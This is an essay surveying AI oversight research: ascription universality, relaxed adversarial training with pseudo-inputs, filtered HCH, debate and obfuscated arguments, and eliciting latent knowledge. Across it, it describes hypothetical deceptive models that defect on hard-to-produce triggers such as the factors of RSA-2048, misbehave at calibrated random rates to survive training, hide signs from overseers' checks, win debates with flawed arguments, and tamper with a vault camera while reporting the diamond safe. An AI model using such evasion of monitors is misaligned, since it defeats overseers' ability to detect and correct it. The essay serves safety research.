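The argument so far assumes that the overseer knows what the model knows. Christiano sketched how an overseer such as HCH might find this out, treating the overseer as a careful Bayesian. A Bayesian gives every hypothesis a prior probability, then raises the probability of those that predicted the evidence well.

He considered several kinds of computation. In most of them, as in the image-labelling example, a search finds a program, *f*, that answers past questions correctly, and engineers then use *f* to answer new ones.

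The easiest case is a program that reasons in explicit steps, drawing conclusions from the facts of a situation and some general rules, or axioms. In Christiano's example, the axioms include the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying.

The overseer can check that claim against the training data. Suppose the data contain 50 hands in which Bob bluffed and 50 in which he did not, and his eyes twitched in 30 of the bluffs and 10 of the other hands. One hypothesis is that Bob twitches in 60% of bluffs and 20% of other hands, and a second is that he twitches in 40% of hands whether or not he is bluffing. The data are about 5,600 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. If the overseer initially gave the second hypothesis 100 times the probability of the first, it would now give the first about 56 times the probability of the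 second.

Once the overseer accepts the axioms, it can follow the program's steps and reach the same conclusions. If Bob's eyes twitch in the next hand, the overseer will raise its estimate that he is bluffing for the same reason *f* does. This is harder if the axioms use concepts that people have no words for, because the overseer then has to work out what the concepts refer to. That is also the main difficulty with the next kind of program.

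### People inside a simulation

Some programs answer a question by simulating a physical situation. They set up the starting conditions, use a model of physics to calculate what happens next, and read the answer off the result. The overseer can run the same model and compare its results with past observations. A match is good evidence that the model is accurate.

But an overseer needs more than accurate physics. Suppose the program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. It can be said to have extensive beliefs about them, even though none of its numbers is labeled with their names. An overseer that could report the position of every atom might still be unable to tell whether Alice was asleep.

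To get from atoms to people, the overseer needs what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, a proposed match between a model's internal quantities and facts that people have words for, such as "this group of atoms is Alice". If Alice is recorded as leaving the room at three o'clock, that group of atoms should go through the door at that time. A hypothesis that fits many such records, without adjustments for each one, becomes very likely to be true. The overseer can also use its general knowledge of people to rule out a hypothesis, for example if the group of atoms it identifies as Alice splits in half and the halves leave by different doors.

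To choose actions that make people happy, a planner that relies on such a simulation must be able to tell whether the simulated people are happy. Universality is necessary for this, but whether it is enough depends on what the simulation "knows". That in turn depends on the informal notion of a "reasonable" way to ascribe beliefs to it. Anyone who infers Alice's mood from her atoms may be supplying most of the reasoning, in which case the simulation should not get credit for knowing her mood. Christiano assumed for the sake of the example that some reasonable method does ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the simulation.

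### An unlabelled table

People already understand deduction and simulation, but a trained model may use a method that works well and resembles nothing people do. Christiano's hypothetical example is a program that forecasts one event, such as a rise in the stock market, by filling in a large square table of numbers.

Each row stands for a statement that is either true or false, and the columns stand for the same statements in the same order. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is meant to be the probability that both statements are true, so each diagonal entry is the probability of a single statement. The program outputs the diagonal entry for the event it has to forecast.

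To fill in the table, the program follows rules that any consistent set of probabilities must obey:

- If statement *i* is certain, the entry for *i* and *j* must equal the probability of *j*.
- If *i* and *j* together imply *k*, the entry for *i* and *j* cannot be greater than the entry for *i* and *k*.
- If each statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the expected square of any weighted sum of statements cannot be negative.

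Many tables satisfy these rules. The program picks the one with the highest log determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table. Roughly, this favours tables that assume no stronger connections between statements than the rules require. The program doesn't record what any row is about, so the overseer has to work that out.

Here is a much smaller table, with three rows:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
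|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Row 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Statement 1 has a probability of 0.2, and statement 2 has a probability of 0.3. The probability that both are true is 0.2, the same as for statement 1 alone, so statement 2 is true whenever statement 1 is. If the statements were independent, the probability that both are true would be only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

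One bridging hypothesis is that row 1 means "it is raining" and row 2 means "the road is wet". Rain wets the road, so row 1 should imply row 2. The road is sometimes wet for other reasons, which fits row 2's higher probability of 0.3. Swapping the labels does not work, because the table would then imply that the road is never wet without rain, and street cleaning also wets the road.

But many other pairs of statements fit equally well. Row 1 could mean "the buses are on strike" and row 2 "the trains are crowded". Row 3 helps the overseer choose between them by adding constraints. Statement 3 has a probability of 0.05 and also implies statement 2, but statements 1 and 3 are both true only 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, as they would be if they were unrelated. "A water main has burst" fits, because a burst main wets the road whether or not it is raining. If the entry for rows 2 and 3 were 0.01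 instead of 0.05, four out of five burst mains would leave the road dry, and the overseer would have to reject at least one of the three labels.

The overseer can also run the program on past days and compare the table with weather records. On days when the program had good information about the weather, the probability in row 1 should be high if it rained and low if it did not. If the probability is high every Monday, whether or not it rained, row 1 does not mean rain. Labels are unlikely to pass hundreds of such tests by coincidence.

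Trying every possible set of labels would take too long. With 1,000 candidate statements, there are almost a billion ways to label three rows, and each extra row multiplies that number by nearly 1,000. The overseer would need a search that builds on partial success, for example by settling the labels for rain and wet roads before looking for the one for burst mains.

### Why the right labels should win

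An overseer could accept that the program makes good forecasts without interpreting the table. This is easy for a Bayesian, since the forecasts have a good record. It is much harder to decide what the other entries mean and whether to believe them.

Christiano's answer relies on the Bayesian preference for simple explanations. Suppose a table has 500 rows and the program imposes 5,000 rules on it. If each rule takes about 20 bits (binary digits) to write down, an overseer that treats the rules as arbitrary needs 100,000 bits to describe them. Choosing a row's label from about 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, so labelling every row takes about 5,000. If the labels are right, many of the rules follow from things the overseer already knows, such as the fact that rain wets roads, and don't need to be written out separately. Each bit saved doubles the explanation's prior probability, so an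 explanation with the correct labels could have a far higher prior probability than one that treats the rules as arbitrary.

The overseer then has two ways to explain the program's success. The first is that the method happens to produce tables which, under these labels, make good forecasts. The second is that the labels are correct and the world tends to match tables with a high log determinant. The second explains both why the program obeys its rules and why its forecasts are good, while the first needs a separate assumption for each. Christiano hoped that this advantage would favour an interpretation exactly when people would accept it after careful thought.

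The overseer has to learn to trust the method from its record, which is also the basis on which training selected it, rather than from a mathematical proof that it works. Christiano chose this example partly because an argument for the method exists, but he did not think a universal overseer could rely on such arguments. Finding the argument may be much harder than finding the method, and a version that people could understand may be much longer than the method itself. Other methods may work without any neat argument to explain them.

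Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative". He had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that applied to a case like this, so he relied on his intuition about what a careful reasoner ought to conclude. The small table makes the task look easier than it would be, because readers already have the words "rain" and "wet road" to try. A trained model's forecasts might depend on things that no one has named.

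### A process that designs another process

People often trust a method before it has a track record. For example, a programmer might write software that searches for mathematical proofs and accepts only those that pass a proof checker. She will trust the first theorem it proves because she understands why the checker rejects invalid proofs. She tests the software mainly to check that she wrote it correctly.

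A capable AI model might begin with strategies that worked in training, then reason its way to a new one and use it with little or no testing. The overseer would then have almost no track record by which to judge the new strategy.

Christiano thought the overseer could use a more direct approach when the original process, *f*, designs another process, *g*. Outsiders trust *g* only because they trust *f*, and *f* has reasons to expect *g* to work. An overseer that dominates *f* knows those reasons. It can use everything *f* knows to understand *g*, so it starts from a better position than it had with *f*. If *g* designs a further process, the overseer can repeat the step.

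A universal overseer would detect a malicious design in the same way. If *f* designs *g* to look like a scheduling program but secretly copy files to another computer, the purpose of the extra code is part of *f*'s reasoning. An overseer that dominates *f* would therefore identify that purpose before anyone ran *g*. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about agents that design other agents, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", like the one that fills in the table.

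### Facts without the mechanism

One commenter asked whether the overseer has to reverse-engineer the whole model, or only enough of it to rule out malicious behaviour. Christiano replied that the overseer has to know what facts the model knows, including those unrelated to malice. He added that this requires less than fully understanding what the model does.

Christiano's example was linear regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum of inputs that best fits past data. A computer could use it to predict house prices from 50 measurements in a fraction of a second, and nobody could choose 50 good weights by hand. But he thought the regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The user has the same data and can see that the formula fits, and the weights don't depend on any further conclusions.

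The overseer may likewise use an intuition because it works. Christiano's example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating theorems without proofs. If other mathematicians prove many of his claims, they have good reason to trust his next one. They need to do more only if his intuition also suggests other facts that they can't check this way. A universal overseer would have to know those facts too.

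The commenter saw a problem with trusting a process on its record. The record fits equally well with the hypothesis that the process makes true statements and the hypothesis that it does so only when someone can check them. The second might therefore end up with a probability of almost 50%, which is far too high for a scheme that relies on such judgements again and again. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, since the result depends on each hypothesis's prior probability. If the first hypothesis starts out 1,000 times as probable as the second, that ratio will be the same after any number of checked statements.

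He also distinguished unreliable statements from dangerous ones. A process that goes wrong where nobody can check it is probably not a catastrophe in itself. It becomes one if the process is working towards a goal and tells the truth to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Its statements then leave out something happening inside it, and an overseer cannot dominate the process without knowing about that. Ordinary errors are easier to tolerate, although even a 0.1% error rate adds up over a long chain of judgements.

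### The conditions for the argument

The overseer needs access to both the computation and the data that produced it. It needed the 100 hands of poker to test the claim about Bob's eyes, and it needed the weather records as well as the table itself to label the table. Access to the finished model alone may not be enough. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger showed this with a table of deceptive answers that contained no trace of the search that produced them.

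The overseer also needs somewhat more computing power than its target. Christiano wanted the extra computation to stay small even when one overseer becomes the target of another. In a chain of ten overseers, the last needs 2.6 times as much computation as the original model if each overseer needs 10% more than its target, but 1,024 times as much if each needs twice as much as its target.

For this to work, finding the right bridging hypothesis must not be much harder than training the model was. Christiano was optimistic because he thought a program that uses low-level physics to explain facts about people must already contain part of the link between the two. This argument seems more convincing for the parts of a model that contribute directly to its answers. Training rewarded the table program only for the one entry it reports, but the overseer has to interpret all the others. Even an overseer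 with enough computing power to run the model a thousand times could fail here if it had no way to tell which of a billion labellings to try first.

Finally, the reward argument assumes that the model will be used in situations like those in training. The argument starts from a model that picks the action with the higher reward, and training can establish this only for the kinds of situations it included. A universal overseer knows what the model knows now, but the model may not know how it will act in situations it has never met.

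## What the overseer could miss and whether it can be built, 2018 to 2025

An overseer that knows everything a model knows may still fail to foresee what the model will do. Christiano illustrated this in 2019 with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The number came from a public factoring challenge, and nobody had found its factors. In his example, a trained model behaves well until it sees those factors in its input, and then does something catastrophic. The factors never appear in training, so the model earns full reward.

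If the model is waiting for the factors as a signal to carry out a plan, then it knows the plan, and a universal overseer would know it too. But the model may have no plan, only a rule in its weights that plays no part in its computation until the factors appear. Such a model doesn't know in any reasonable sense that it will misbehave, so a universal overseer need not know it either.

### What a clean record is worth

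Engineers might hope that enough testing would expose such a rule. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger calculated how much reassurance a clean record gives. Assume that a model has acted acceptably *n* times in training and will act *m* times afterwards, in situations of the same kind. Assume also that every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of at least one unacceptable action after training is then

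*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After a million actions without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 actions and 50% over the next million. A model will probably fail at some point if people use it much more than they tested it.

Situations after training will also differ from those in training, and a deceptive model will look for the differences. The date is an obvious one. A model that finds no difference can still misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of getting through training unnoticed. Hubinger worked out the best rate for a model that cares only about misbehaving at least once after training. If that model gets through training, the chance that it later misbehaves is *m* / (*m* + *n*), almost the same as in the first calculation.

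### Describing a situation without constructing it

Adversarial training is a more active way to find rare failures. A second AI system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the training algorithm penalises the model for that behaviour. Christiano wanted a standard of acceptable behaviour that would not make a hard task much harder. He also wanted any model that always met the standard and earned a high average reward to be safe. Under this standard, a model may make honest mistakes or fail to do anything useful.

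An ordinary adversary cannot trigger the RSA-2048 rule, because it would have to factor the number first. The model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result, which is much easier. Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model can use any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. It could wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, in which case the adversary could not even show that a suitable input exists.

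Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input, an example being "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048." The overseer then studies the model to judge what it would do in that situation. This can be easy with an ordinary computer program. If an engineer finds an instruction to delete all files whenever two numbers in the input multiply to RSA-2048, they know what it does without knowing the numbers.

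Some descriptions would be unfair to the model. For example, no model can behave acceptably in "a situation in which the model kills everyone", because the description already includes the unacceptable behaviour. Christiano therefore wanted to limit the pseudo-inputs so that a good model could pass on all of them, while the adversary could still easily find one on which a bad model fails.

### Hubinger's penalty

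Hubinger used probabilities to avoid having to draw up that limit. Let M be the model and Amp(M) an amplified version of it, such as a person working with many copies of M. Amp(M) acts as the adversary and also makes the estimates. The penalty on M is

L_M = P_M(Adv(M)(*x*) | *x* ∼ deploy) · P_M(C(M, *x*) | Adv(M)(*x*), *x* ∼ deploy)

"*x* ∼ deploy" means that *x* is a situation drawn from those the model will meet after training. Adv(M) is the adversary's description, and Adv(M)(*x*) means that *x* fits it. C(M, *x*) means that M behaves unacceptably in *x*. P_M is the probability that Amp(M) gives when asked. The penalty is the chance that the described situation comes up, multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves if it does.

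For example, Amp(M) might estimate a 0.1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear and, after inspecting the model, a 90% chance that the model would misbehave if they did. The penalty would be 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. For a model without the rule, the 90% might fall to 0.01%, and the penalty to 0.0000001. Training would favour the second model even though neither model has received the factors as input.

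The unfair description, "a situation in which the model kills everyone", no longer needs to be banned. A model certainly misbehaves in that situation, but the penalty also depends on how likely the situation is, and that probability is tiny for a safe model.

The penalty can fall well short of the real risk. If a model has ten unrelated triggers, each with a 0.01% chance of causing misbehaviour, the total risk is about 0.1%, but a description of one trigger gives a penalty of only 0.01%. The adversary can raise the penalty by describing all ten together. It could also offer "any input on which the model misbehaves", which covers the whole risk but doesn't help anyone estimate it. Hubinger allowed even this description, arguing that either the adversary or whoever estimates the probabilities has to discover how the model might fail.

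### What the overseer would have to see

Hubinger listed the conditions for the penalty to work. Amp(M) must estimate a low risk only when the risk is low. Every dangerous model must have some description that would convince Amp(M) of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it. Training must also be able to reach a safe model that Amp(M) can confidently recognise as safe.

He thought recognising a safe model would be the hardest part. An overseer should start out unconvinced that any model it can't read is safe, so with a dangerous model it only has to stay unconvinced. To recognise a safe model, it has to remove almost all its doubt. Even if it has understood 99% of a network and found nothing wrong, a rule about RSA-2048 could easily fit in the other 1%. Hubinger's plan therefore needs models that are almost entirely readable and still perform about as well as unreadable ones.

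This differs from universality in two ways. The overseer doesn't have to match the model's knowledge of chemistry or poker, because only questions about the model's own behaviour matter. But on those questions, Hubinger wanted the overseer to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. Epistemic dominance gives little guidance on how to meet this demanding requirement, since it compares expectations and doesn't describe what the overseer should look for inside a network.

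Hubinger suggested that it might help to build the model with separate parts for its picture of the world, its method of searching for actions and its objective, so that the overseer could concentrate on the objective. Shah was sceptical because he expected that many kinds of intelligence would not divide up this way. As an alternative, Hubinger proposed a model that only predicts and has no objective to inspect. One reader replied that such a model might still contain a powerful search, because predicting Apple's share price very accurately might require solving the company's engineering problems to work out whether its engineers would succeed.

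Another reader worried that training with the penalty would reward a model for hiding the signs the overseer looks for, as well as for becoming safe. Hubinger replied that the overseer's checks only have to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the training algorithm might exploit a weakness in the checks by accident, but the model would not be trying to fool them. He hoped the overseer could enforce some simple, easily checked property that rules out deception. This answer is reasonable if the checks are in place from the start of training, but it would fail if they missed even one transition to deception.

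Pseudo-inputs made Shah noticeably more optimistic about adversarial training, which he had thought could never provide a guarantee. He noted that the adversary still has to find every weakness in which the model is working against people, but these may be easier to identify than ordinary mistakes, which it doesn't need to find. Even if the adversary succeeded in every known case, the model could still have an unnoticed trigger like RSA-2048.

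Researchers have since tried a related method, latent adversarial training, in which the adversary alters a network's activations directly. If a network can recognise the factors of RSA-2048, some pattern of activations must occur when it does, and an adversary might produce that pattern without factoring anything. In experiments with image and language models, this training could make models more robust to failures that no training example had triggered. However, the overseer may not know what situation an altered activation corresponds to, or whether that situation could ever arise.

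### An overseer made from the model

Amp(M) consists largely of copies of M. If M is deceptive, the copies might conceal the deception, which would make the description, the estimates and the judgement worthless. Hubinger called this the recursion problem.

He suggested keeping people in the amplified team, at least early on, and using an older, trusted version of the model to check newer ones. Suppose an overseer built from the model at training step 1,000 is reliable for the next 49 steps. At step 1,049, engineers can use it to find the first unacceptable version since step 1,000. They check the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving until they find it, which takes about six checks. They then retrain from just before the problem began, in a way that prevents it. The search assumes that the problem persists once it appears. The engineers also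 need to know how quickly the old overseer becomes unreliable, because a model that has already learned to deceive it will pass every check.

Christiano's remedy for bad reasoning inside HCH, the tree of people who pass one another subquestions, also has a system check itself. It uses two procedures, called Filter and Filtered-HCH. Filtered-HCH answers a question as HCH would, but sends its subquestions to other instances of Filtered-HCH. Before returning the answer, it gives Filter a transcript of all the questions and answers that led to it. Filter asks Filtered-HCH for the argument most likely to show that something is wrong with the transcript, then asks whether the transcript is acceptable in light of that argument. If Filtered-HCH judges it unacceptable, the person who asked the original question gets a blank instead of an answer.

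The people who produced the transcript trusted the answers to their subquestions, but the people who check it treat the whole transcript as untrusted text. A malicious computation that spread through the first group therefore does not automatically control the second.

### When three checks are better than one

A formula gives the chance that Filter's majority vote fails. Let ε be the chance that an HCH computation turns malicious, and let each check need *k* times as much computation, so that it fails with probability *k*ε. If the three checks are independent, exactly two fail with probability 3(*k*ε)²(1 − *k*ε), and all three with probability (*k*ε)³. The total is

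3(*k*ε)² − 2(*k*ε)³

With ε = 0.0001 and *k* = 10, each check fails with probability 0.001. The majority fails with probability 0.000002998, or about 3 in a million. An unchecked computation turns malicious 100 times in a million, so the filter cuts the risk to about a thirtieth of that. At this value of ε, the majority becomes less reliable than the unchecked computation once *k* reaches about 58.

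Majority voting is possible because each check ends in a yes or a no. If three teams each wrote an essay on economic policy, all three essays would be different, so there would be no majority.

The weak assumption in this calculation is that the checks fail independently. If 1% of failures come from something that affects all three checks at once, those shared failures alone have a probability of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 10 in a million, which is more than three times the figure calculated above. Adding more checks would not reduce this probability.

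The checks are likely to fail together because the same kind of people carry them out, following the same procedure and reading the same transcript. A persuasive false argument that fools one checker will probably fool the others. An attacker would look for such an argument, so the failures that matter most are the least likely to be independent. Shah said he did not understand well how Christiano's fallback, a smaller HCH, would deal with such attacks. He wanted a concrete example of a malicious computation arising among people who see only inputs that are safe for them.

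*Universality and the "Filter"* (2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship, describes a failure that requires no malice. A trusted HCH team working on social welfare proposes turning everyone's skin blue because this scores higher on the team's measures than any of its earlier proposals. A council of people reviews the plan, is reassured by the team's record and approves it. A third of the world's people have blue skin before anyone stops the project, which by then has damaged people's health and ended customs they cared about. The proposed filter would have looked for objections outside the team's measures, such as in health data and literature.

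The story suggests making checks less alike by giving the checkers information that the team did not use. But one commenter asked how the filter would be better than telling human overseers to be careful. It would be better only if it drew on more knowledge than the council had, which would require something close to universality. The essay concedes that the filter barely exists and that nobody has defined what counts as a problematic result.

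### Which questions a debate can settle

Both the penalty and the filter need an overseer that knows roughly as much as a universal one. Besides debate and HCH with perfect search, Christiano suggested a third idealised candidate in *Towards formalizing universality*. This candidate uses HCH to pick the most informative advice for a question from all possible advice up to a certain length, and then to answer the question using that advice.

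His practical candidates also included HCH with tools for interpreting the target model's internal computations, but he considered none of them "plausibly universal without some additional mechanisms". He did not say this of the idealised versions, although he thought they might need further protection against bad inputs.

The main mathematical result about these candidates comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a debate with optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The time the judge needs also grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

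Chess shows how a judge with so little time can still reach the right answer. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 moves from some position. With 30 choices at each of 80 turns, there are about 10¹¹⁸ possible games, far too many for the judge to examine. But one debater can play White and the other Black. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the answer is yes, so the judge needs only to know the rules and read one game of at most 80 turns.

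Without an opponent, an AI system can convince this judge only of answers that have a short proof, such as the two factors of a large number. Questions with such answers form the class NP. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains many questions outside NP.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, took turns choosing them. The debaters had access to the whole picture, so the judge benefited from information it didn't have. But the task was simple enough for the debaters to play well.

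The PSPACE result does not show that debate is universal. It assumes a judge who applies an exact rule without mistakes, and a question such as whether a computer design is safe has no exact rule. A model's prediction may also be justified by millions of examples in a way that nobody can break down into moves in a debate. The result also assumes that the debaters play optimally, but finding the best move may be far beyond any real computer.

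### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater could exploit this last condition. The dishonest debater presents an argument for a false conclusion, with an error in one of its many steps. Neither debater knows which step is wrong, so the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but cannot show the judge a specific error.

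For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater has to choose which to challenge without knowing where the factor is. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen half. They continue this way for about a thousand splits in all, until one number remains that the judge can test by division. If the honest debater chooses wrongly even once, the last claim is true and the dishonest debater wins.

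The PSPACE result still holds because a perfect debater would know the factors and choose correctly every time, but a real debater would almost certainly lose. In this example, the honest side could show the judge the quick test instead, but on many questions it would have no alternative like that.

The honest debater can object that such a long argument probably has a mistake in it, but a judge who always accepted this objection would also reject long arguments that are correct.

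This is a serious problem for debate as a universal overseer, because both debaters know that the conclusion is false and the judge does not learn that it is. The judge would not have to find the error to know as much as the debaters, since the dishonest debater does not know where it is.

### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

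The estimator no longer has to locate the error. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false, but neither side can identify it. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover has not established its conclusion. To do better, the prover would have to identify a step that deserves a noticeably different probability, which it cannot do.

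But an estimator could respond the same way to a sound argument with 1,000 steps. An honest prover could show that any particular step deserves a probability of 100%, but a correction of 0.1 percentage points is easy to miss, and the prover would need 1,000 of them. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption, which is that for each true conclusion, the prover can find an argument that still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

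A conclusion that rests on many separate measurements can be stable. If 900 out of 1,000 measurements support it and 600 would be enough, slightly lower confidence in each one makes no difference. A chain of 1,000 deductions in which every step is essential is not stable. So although Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed a way for dishonest debaters to win, debate may still be unable to establish some conclusions that a model has correctly reached. An overseer that has to match all of the model's knowledge needs those conclusions too.

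### Whether a supervisor learns what a planner learns

Christiano discussed a more practical version of the question in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI alignment company. Alfour doubted that an AI supervisor could keep up with the system it supervised.

They considered a single neural network that acts as both a planner, which proposes plans, and a supervisor, which answers a person's questions about them. For example, the person might ask what will happen to the temperature in a room if someone turns on a machine, and the supervisor might give a 30% chance that it will fall. The person uses such answers to score the plan, and this score trains the planner. The person also questions the supervisor about its answers and compares them with alternatives, and those judgements train the supervisor.

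Alfour imagined a supervisor that could judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead. The planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. It then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that would have a disastrous effect in the distant future, and the supervisor and the person approve it.

Christiano objected that the story left out how the planner gained this ability. Neither part of the network has lived through the consequences of a ten-year plan. If the planner learned to think further ahead by reasoning, or by extending a method that worked over shorter periods, the supervisor could learn the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by trying things in the world, such as ten teaching techniques from the internet, of which only the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of all ten attempts, as well as the output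 of any calculator or other tool the planner used.

Alfour's deeper concern was that the important reasoning might move outside the network. A model can keep notes on the internet, use other programs or build a successor, until its own beliefs account for only a small part of what the whole system does. Tools that read the network would then miss most of the reasoning. Christiano thought part of this problem would pass to the AI itself. If people can align the first AI system, it can work on aligning whatever it builds, and its overseers can consider the effects on alignment when they score its plans. Alfour was not convinced that the system would notice its reasoning moving outside the network, or care about the problem as much as people do.

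They did agree that a model working with tools as simple as pencil and paper can reason in ways that the model alone cannot. In principle, the combination could deliberately disempower everyone without the model internally representing that fact. Even an overseer that knew everything in the network would miss it. To catch it, the overseer would have to dominate the whole system, including the notes, just as it had to dominate the process that produced Hubinger's table of deceptive answers. Christiano also accepted that adversarial training and interpretability would do little about this risk. He was less worried than Alfour because he expected AI systems to be better than people at dealing with the problem by the time it became severe.

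They also disagreed about how much researchers could learn in advance. Alfour expected that as models interacted more with the world, they would start representing information in new ways that the tools could not read. Christiano answered that models already change how they represent information constantly, so researchers can test their tools against such changes now, on models that are not yet dangerous. Alfour doubted that tools that worked in the laboratory would keep working outside it.

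Christiano's reply about shared data is partly persuasive, because the supervisor has access to everything the planner has learned, unlike the overseer in the plagiarism example. But access does not ensure that the supervisor will use this knowledge in its answers. Christiano argued that training can always produce a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, and will produce a different supervisor only if it scores better. Since a person does the scoring, a supervisor that gives false answers might score better. For example, if the planner has worked out that a plan will disable an alarm, and the person sees no sign of this, the person may judge "the alarm will keep working" to be the more accurate answer. Christiano told Alfour that his own research focused on cases like this, where the planner understands a consequence of its plan but the supervisor does not use that understanding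 in its answer.

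## Getting the model to report what it knows, 2021 to 2026

Christiano had already covered the kind of case he described to Alfour in a long technical report. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, in 2021, and that December Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) published *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses or represents but does not report. The report restated the problem of informed oversight so that the overseer did not need to be able to outthink the target model. Engineers would instead train a reporter, an extra part of the model's own network that reads its activations and answers people's questions. The hard part is training a reporter that answers from the model's latent knowledge rather than telling people what they already believe.

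### A diamond and a tampered camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many machines that nobody knows how to operate together. A trained model takes the camera's current picture and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried them out. A search program runs many sequences through the model and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

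Some action sequences keep thieves out, while others let a thief take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The predicted videos look the same, so the search may pick either kind. The owner could add more cameras, but would have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show with a screen in front of it, something in its computation must reflect the screen. The owner could reject the plan given an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", even without understanding how the theft works.

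### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to train the reporter on situations that people fully understand. During training, for example, a weak AI could run the vault and tamper with the camera only in ways that anyone would notice. Engineers would hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI runs the vault.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrated how this could fail by imagining that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which directly affect which others and probabilities for each effect. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has one for where the diamond is.

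A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the diamond in the thief's bag and answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from only the actions and the predicted video, so it says the diamond is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to every correctly labelled training question, so they score the same on those questions. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, and any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 questions, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and scores 100%, while a perfect direct translator scores 99.8%.

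In the report, the three researchers set such mistakes aside and ask whether any training strategy would produce the direct translator even with perfect labels. They treat this as a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter. A strategy that fails this demanding standard may still work on many real models. The researchers chose it because they feared that methods tested only on existing models would fail soon after models became more capable than people.

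### Better answers to train on

One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gets the question wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

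But the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. It would then match every label the operator provides. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, because it can reason only with human concepts.

AI assistants could teach people the missing science so that they can label harder attacks. The counterexample is a case where training finds useful patterns with less compute than it takes to explain them scientifically. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The method can add only a little to the compute needed to train the original model, so people may reach that limit before they understand everything the predictor uses.

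Imitative generalization, a more speculative strategy, is a direct search for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt the best changes and use them to label the training data. Ideally, these changes would add facts about transistors and leave the idea of a diamond intact. But the picture that gives the best predictions may not include diamonds or thieves at all. People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

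Attempts to solve the problem with better data fail because of this mismatch of concepts. People might recognise the right match between the new variables and familiar things once they saw it, but training needs a rule that can distinguish it from a wrong match that gives the same answers.

### Making dishonesty expensive

The other approach is to penalise features of the reporter's computation that suggest it is a human simulator. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, but that dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets larger. If human reasoning takes 10 million numbers to describe, the penalty favours the direct translator when the dictionary takes 1 million, but favours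 the human simulator when a larger predictor needs a dictionary of 50 million.

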